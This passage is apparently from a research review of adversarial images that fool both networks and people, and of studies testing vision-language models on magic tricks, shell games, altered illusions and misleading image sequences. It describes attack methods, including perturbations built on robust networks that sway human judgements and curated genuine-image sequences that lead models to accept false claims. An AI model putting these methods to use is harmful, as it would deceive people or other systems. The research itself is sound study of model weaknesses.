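Changing the source network affects people much more than any of the methods above. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 with attacks built on versions given different amounts of adversarial training. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine kinds of animal.

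The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a length of 30, in pictures made of 150,528 numbers that each run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each number by about 20 steps out of 255. The difference between two ordinary photographs typically has a length of about 130, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people from recognising an object.

With changes of this size, untargeted attacks built on one of the adversarially trained networks led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90 percent of the time. Targeted attacks led people to choose the target animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Attacks built on the ordinary network had little effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, didn't work either, so the targeted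 attacks were a much more efficient way to suggest that animal.

The untargeted attacks worked about equally well whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds, so short viewing times do not explain the result. Targeted attacks also worked on internet photographs unrelated to the nine animals (55 percent) and on random noise (70 percent).

The likely explanation is that an attack on an ordinary network can rely on faint patterns that hardly affect people. An attack on an adversarially trained network has to change larger patterns that people also use, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of fur. The same reasoning explains why attacks on such a network also transferred better to a second copy trained from different random starting weights.

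The size of the perturbations used in adversarial training also mattered. The best source model for attacking people had been trained against perturbations of length 3. Training at length 1 produced much weaker attacks, and training at length 10 made them somewhat less efficient. In this respect, people resemble Springer and colleagues' robust target models more than their ordinary ones, for which much milder training was often best.

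Perturbations still typically had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as a copy of the source network. Gaziv and colleagues tested only one network design, so other designs may be closer to human vision or further from it.

These attacks may not actually fool people. An adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but if most people who look at an altered picture of a frog for most of a second call it a dog, perhaps the picture now shows something more like a dog. Gaziv and colleagues counted any departure from the original label as an error, so their experiment can't settle this. It does show that people and the network respond to the same change.

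The changes can also help people learn. *L-WISE* (2024) taught people unfamiliar categories, using an adversarially trained network to make the training pictures easier to classify and to choose pictures of suitable difficulty. Learners became more accurate on new, unaltered pictures and finished their training sooner.

### Robust classifiers that disagree with people

An attack can transfer to people even if they and the source network divide categories differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using four adversarially trained classifiers. They searched an image generator's output for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of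 1,008 pictures.

Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time on the pictures built to divide it from another. The average had to be about 50 percent, because each choice a person made matched one of the two classifiers and not the other. No classifier did much better than its rivals, though one could have. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that matched human judgement scored about 86 to 88 percent. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time.

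Seventeen other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures give a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Two of the classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with a person. The more robust classifiers were not measurably closer to human judgement.

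Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only near ordinary photographs. The generated pictures could lie well outside that region. This can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Gaziv and colleagues' strongest perturbations were also ten times as large as those used to train their best source model.

How each study found its pictures probably matters more. Gaziv and colleagues' attacks can work as long as some patterns affect both the network and people. Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree, which favours whatever the classifiers do not share. The 2026 results therefore do not contradict the earlier finding that attacks transfer to people, but they count against using it as proof that a robust classifier sees categories as people do.

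Neither study can show how much of a person's vulnerability is individual. Reznik and colleagues note that people may have their own weaknesses, as single networks do, but that these are difficult to find because it is hard to build an attack on one particular person. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) approaches the problem with pictures that lie on the boundary between two of a network's labels, in the expectation that different people would see different things in them. With a limited amount of data on people's choices, the researchers were able to adjust networks to reflect these differences. An attacker with a model of one viewer would not have to rely on weaknesses that all viewers share.

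## Whether magic tricks and illusions fool AI models

Researchers have tested AI models on magic tricks and visual illusions that people invented to fool other people. The models get many of them wrong, but often for different reasons than people do. Some failures that looked general in early 2026 had disappeared from the best models by the end of the year.

### A tracking network as a spectator

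Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019), in *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, used DeepLabCut, a neural network that scientists normally use to track animals' body parts. A professional magician performed short coin tricks on video, without speech or trick props. One of the researchers marked the coins in about 5 percent of the frames, and the network learned to mark them in the rest. When a coin was out of sight, she clicked where she thought it was, for example in the closed left fist, so the network learned to place hidden coins where a person would expect them.

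| What the magician does | Person | Network | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly throws or drops a coin (two tricks) | Fooled | Fooled | The coin is out of sight for most of the trick, and both place it in the closed fist |
| Drags coins that are visible only at times | Fooled | Not fooled | A person can't keep up, but the network examines every frame |
| Places a coin on the table in full view | Fooled | Not fooled | The person's attention is elsewhere, but the network examines the whole picture |
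| Grasps coins with both hands | Fooled | Not fooled | People assume that each hand takes one coin, which the network never learned |
| Throws the coin clumsily, so that it shows | Not fooled | Fooled | The coin is edge-on and looks like a rod, while the network had learned to recognise discs |
| Grasps the coins slowly | Not fooled | Not fooled | It is easy to see how many coins each hand takes |

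Zaghi-Lara and colleagues conclude that at least some tricks can transfer from people to machines. The first row is weak evidence for this, because the network learned to guess where hidden coins were from a person's guesses. The researchers also tested it on other frames of the same videos it had learned from, so we don't know how it would do on a new trick. Even on these videos, the network sometimes marked the magician's eyes or jacket buttons when a hand hid the coin in an unfamiliar posture. The "person" column is the researchers' own judgement, not a count of spectators.

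The rows where the person and the network differ are more informative. The network processes each frame separately and would mark the same spots if the video ran backwards, so a trick that depends on speed or on where someone is looking cannot fool it. But it failed when a coin was seen from an unusual angle, which would hardly trouble a person.

### Explaining a trick from the video

Newer models can describe a video in words, so researchers can ask them how a trick works. For *MagicBench*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 402 videos of tricks and sorted them by what the magician says. In 146 videos the magician lies about what is happening, in 91 the talk directs attention to the wrong place, in 83 the talk is irrelevant, and 82 are silent. Three experts used a tutorial for each trick to write down its real method. GPT-4o then compared each model's explanation with that method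 and scored it from 0 to 10.

The models were GPT-4o itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They received still frames from the video, four per second for short clips, either alone or with a transcript of the magician's words. The transcript was empty for silent tricks. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum, so a score of 33 doesn't mean the model solved a third of the tricks.

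| Model | Input | Lie | Misdirection | Patter | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Frames only | 33.0 | 38.1 | 34.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | Frames and transcript | 43.4 | 43.3 | 33.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frames only | 47.3 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frames and transcript | 42.1 | 45.8 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames only | 32.4 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames and transcript | 48.7 | 40.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |

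GPT-4o and Qwen explained tricks better when they also had a transcript full of lies. According to the paper's text, deceptive transcripts helped all three models, but in its figures Gemini scored 5.2 points lower with lies and 0.5 points lower with misdirection.

A magician's lie can help a model because it names the object that matters. When a magician falsely says "Look, the string snapped!", the sentence still identifies the string as the object to look for. In a test on 50 of the videos with lies, giving GPT-4o only key nouns such as "coin" raised its score to 44.2, about as much as giving it the whole transcript did. The words "Look here" made almost no difference.

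The drop on silent tricks is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues think the models rely on language to start searching a picture. But models given a transcript were also instructed to check the magician's words against the frames, and a silent trick has no words to check. The researchers tried to make the two sets of instructions equally demanding, but the wording clearly matters, since GPT-4o scored only 4.4 with a more neutral instruction and the same empty transcript.

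The models can often explain a method when the video shows it clearly. When the researchers magnified the important part of the picture in 20 videos, the average score rose from 11.3 to 63.2. They had chosen videos on which the model did well without a transcript and badly with one, so some of that rise would probably have happened without the magnification.

### Failing to explain a trick and being fooled by it

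*MagicBench* has no human baseline. Experts wrote the methods and checked the grading, but nobody watched the tricks as an ordinary spectator. People rarely work out tricks either. When Olson and colleagues asked teenagers and adults about the vanishing pen trick, only 5 percent gave the right method at first. The two studies used different tricks and scoring, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the models' low scores alone don't show that they are worse than people at working out tricks.

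A model can also fail to explain a trick without being fooled by it. Someone who says "the coin must be up your sleeve" may be wrong about the method, but doesn't believe that the coin has ceased to exist. Huang and colleagues partly capture this difference with a separate score for resisting the false story, which is higher when a model rejects the magician's claim or gives a physical explanation that contradicts it. On the videos with lies, adding the transcript raised this score from 45.2 to 61.2 for GPT-4o, from 51.9 to 66.0 for Gemini and from 52.8 to 63.5 for Qwen. Gemini's score rose even though the transcript made it worse at explaining these tricks.

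Even this score mixes different mistakes, because a model that wrongly suggests a hidden magnet gets the same low mark as one that accepts that the coin melted. The instructions also told the models that they were watching a magic trick, and the versions used for the table told them to be sceptical.

The experiments with monkeys and jays suggest a more direct test, which *MagicBench* doesn't include. A researcher could show a model a video of a French Drop, stop it before the reveal, and ask which hand holds the coin. If the model chose the empty hand, but chose correctly after a real hand-over, it would have made the same mistake as a human spectator.

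### Following a ball under a cup

In the shell game, a ball goes under one of several identical cups, someone swaps the cups around, and the viewer says where the ball ended up. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (March 2026), Liu and Lee tested models on 100 computer-generated videos of the game, half with three cups and half with three playing cards, each with five swaps. All the existing models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as guessing, which gives one right answer in three.

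Even a single swap made performance drop sharply. Gemini 3 Pro often listed swaps that had never happened, sometimes for videos with no swaps at all. An older collection of real videos had hidden the problem because some of its cups were transparent or looked different from one another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 percent on that collection's cup games, but 31 percent once Liu and Lee kept only games with three identical cups and at least one swap.

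The game is hard for these models because the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. Suppose the ball starts in the middle. If the left and middle cups change places and then the left and right cups do, the ball ends up on the right. If the order of the swaps is reversed, it ends up on the left. A model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of such steps before it answers, unless it writes down intermediate results. Liu and Lee therefore trained an open model, Molmo2, to write the object's position every half second before answering, and its accuracy rose to 91 percent.

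By late 2026, several commercial models could solve the short games without special training, as long as they reasoned in writing first. The table's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 come from *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Reasons before answering | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps |
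|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 32% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 30% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 84% | 92% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 96% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 94% | 96% | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 | Yes | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| RecurrentVLM | No | 100% | 100% | 91% |

GPT-6.1 also answered 92.5 percent of 107 real cup games correctly. It scored 91.3 percent when Yang and colleagues mirrored the videos, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. The open models they tested without special training still scored close to chance.

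RecurrentVLM is a small open model that Ye and colleagues modified so that its layers carry the ball's position forward from one moment of the video to the next. An unmodified copy with the same training also scored 100 percent on the short games, but only 37 percent on games with 16 swaps. In a related shell game, the researchers could read the ball's position in this copy only at increasingly deep layers, about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, until no layers were left after about ten swaps.

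All these games use honest swaps, which people find easy to follow. A model that loses track of the ball has not fallen for a trick, because there was no secret move. It would also lose a rigged game, but not because of the magician's skill. Models that can follow honest swaps make better subjects for a magic experiment, because a fake move can only mislead a viewer that would have followed the real one.

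### Textbook answers to altered illusions

An illusion can reveal how a viewer processes a picture, but a model's training data may already describe the famous ones. For *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made versions of ten classic illusions with the illusion removed. In the altered Müller-Lyer figure, the two lines really did have very different lengths, and an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the strongest of the eight models tested, still treated most of these pictures as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they did so for nearly all the pictures.

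A model that gives the textbook answer here calls unequal lines equal, the reverse of the human error of seeing equal lines as unequal. Ullman argues that the models therefore probably gave human-sounding answers to the original illusions by matching them to familiar examples, not by perceiving them in a similar way to people. The study used only one altered picture per illusion, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

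Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 newer models on many versions of 27 illusions. They altered the classic pictures so that the textbook answer became wrong, for example by making two equal circles different sizes. They also made copies of the classic and altered pictures without the misleading surroundings, such as the rings of other circles. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?").

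| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic, no surroundings | Altered, no surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

### The same wrong answer from different causes

GPT-5 and the small Qwen model both failed on most altered illusions, but the last column suggests they failed for different reasons. Qwen failed slightly more often without the misleading surroundings than with them, so it probably could not see the difference. GPT-5 saw the difference about half the time without the surroundings and almost never with them. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 recognised a famous illusion and gave the remembered answer. Its accuracy stayed between 0 and 5 percent even when the change was large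 enough for people to notice reliably.

To compare models, the researchers divided the fall in accuracy on the illusions by the fall on the pictures without surroundings:

R = (classic − altered, with surroundings) / (classic − altered, without surroundings)

GPT-5 has an R of 1.97 (87.3/44.3), so the alteration did about twice as much damage when the picture looked like a famous illusion. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an R of 0.13. Claude Opus 4.1 has an R of 1.01, which Sun and colleagues interpret as competition between memory and perception.

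They also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer based only on the picture. GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions rose from 2.0 to 66.0 percent, about the same as without the surroundings, so it could evidently detect the difference. But its accuracy on classic size illusions fell from 98.4 to 14.1 percent, even though it stayed at 100 percent on the same shapes without the surroundings.

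That last result looks surprisingly human. Once GPT-5 stopped relying on the textbook answer, it mostly failed to recognise equal shapes as equal, and only when the misleading surroundings were present. The surroundings may have misled it, as they mislead people. Or it may have recognised the illusion and taken the instruction as a hint that the usual answer was wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the similar error is poor evidence that GPT-5 and people make it for the same reason.

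Knowing about illusions can also raise a model's score even when it can't see the pictures. For *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,004 questions about illusions and odd pictures, such as a hand with six fingers. People got 93.3 percent right on average, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 69.2 percent. GPT-4-Turbo, given the questions without the pictures, still got 88 percent right on motion illusions, probably by guessing that the pictures weren't really moving. It got only 3 percent right on the odd pictures, where the familiar answer is usually wrong. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step barely changed its average score.

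External tools may help models with altered illusions. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) let a model draw lines on a picture, crop it and compare parts side by side. They report that this also worked on unfamiliar variants. The newest model in the other three illusion studies dates from late 2025, so we can't tell from them how the models of late 2026 would do. Models have improved at the shell game, so we shouldn't assume that the same weaknesses remain.

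### Genuine pictures that suggest a false story

Some magic tricks let spectators see everything important and still lead them to the wrong conclusion. In *VisualMontage* (November 2026), Hu, Wei and colleagues did something similar with recent models. They selected and ordered unaltered images from real recordings and short films, usually with accurate captions, so that together the images suggested something false. For example, pictures of residents waiting and of a rescue boat leaving can suggest that rescuers abandoned people, if no picture shows the evacuation in between.

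The study reports transfer across models. The researchers built sequences for 544 false claims and showed the same sequences to 12 models, without adapting them to any model. The six commercial models accepted the false claim 61.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 48.6 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 70.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The other four commercial models were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Six open models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families averaged 68.7 percent. These percentages are shares of all answers, not transfer rates, and they don't show whether the same sequences misled every model.

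The models probably did not simply agree with whatever they were asked, because in control tests without any pictures they accepted the claims less than 2 percent of the time on average. When they saw frames sampled from the whole video, in order or shuffled, the average was below 10 percent for both groups. The choice of pictures therefore had a large effect. In one set of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the claim 72.1 percent of the time from the images alone and 63.7 percent of the time when it saw the sequence with its captions. Hu and colleagues suggest that accurate captions leave less room for a false inference.

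A model that sees two pictures and infers an event between them that never happened makes much the same kind of error as a spectator who sees two hands meet and wrongly infers that a coin has passed between them. The main experiments did not include human viewers, so we don't know how often people would believe the same false stories.
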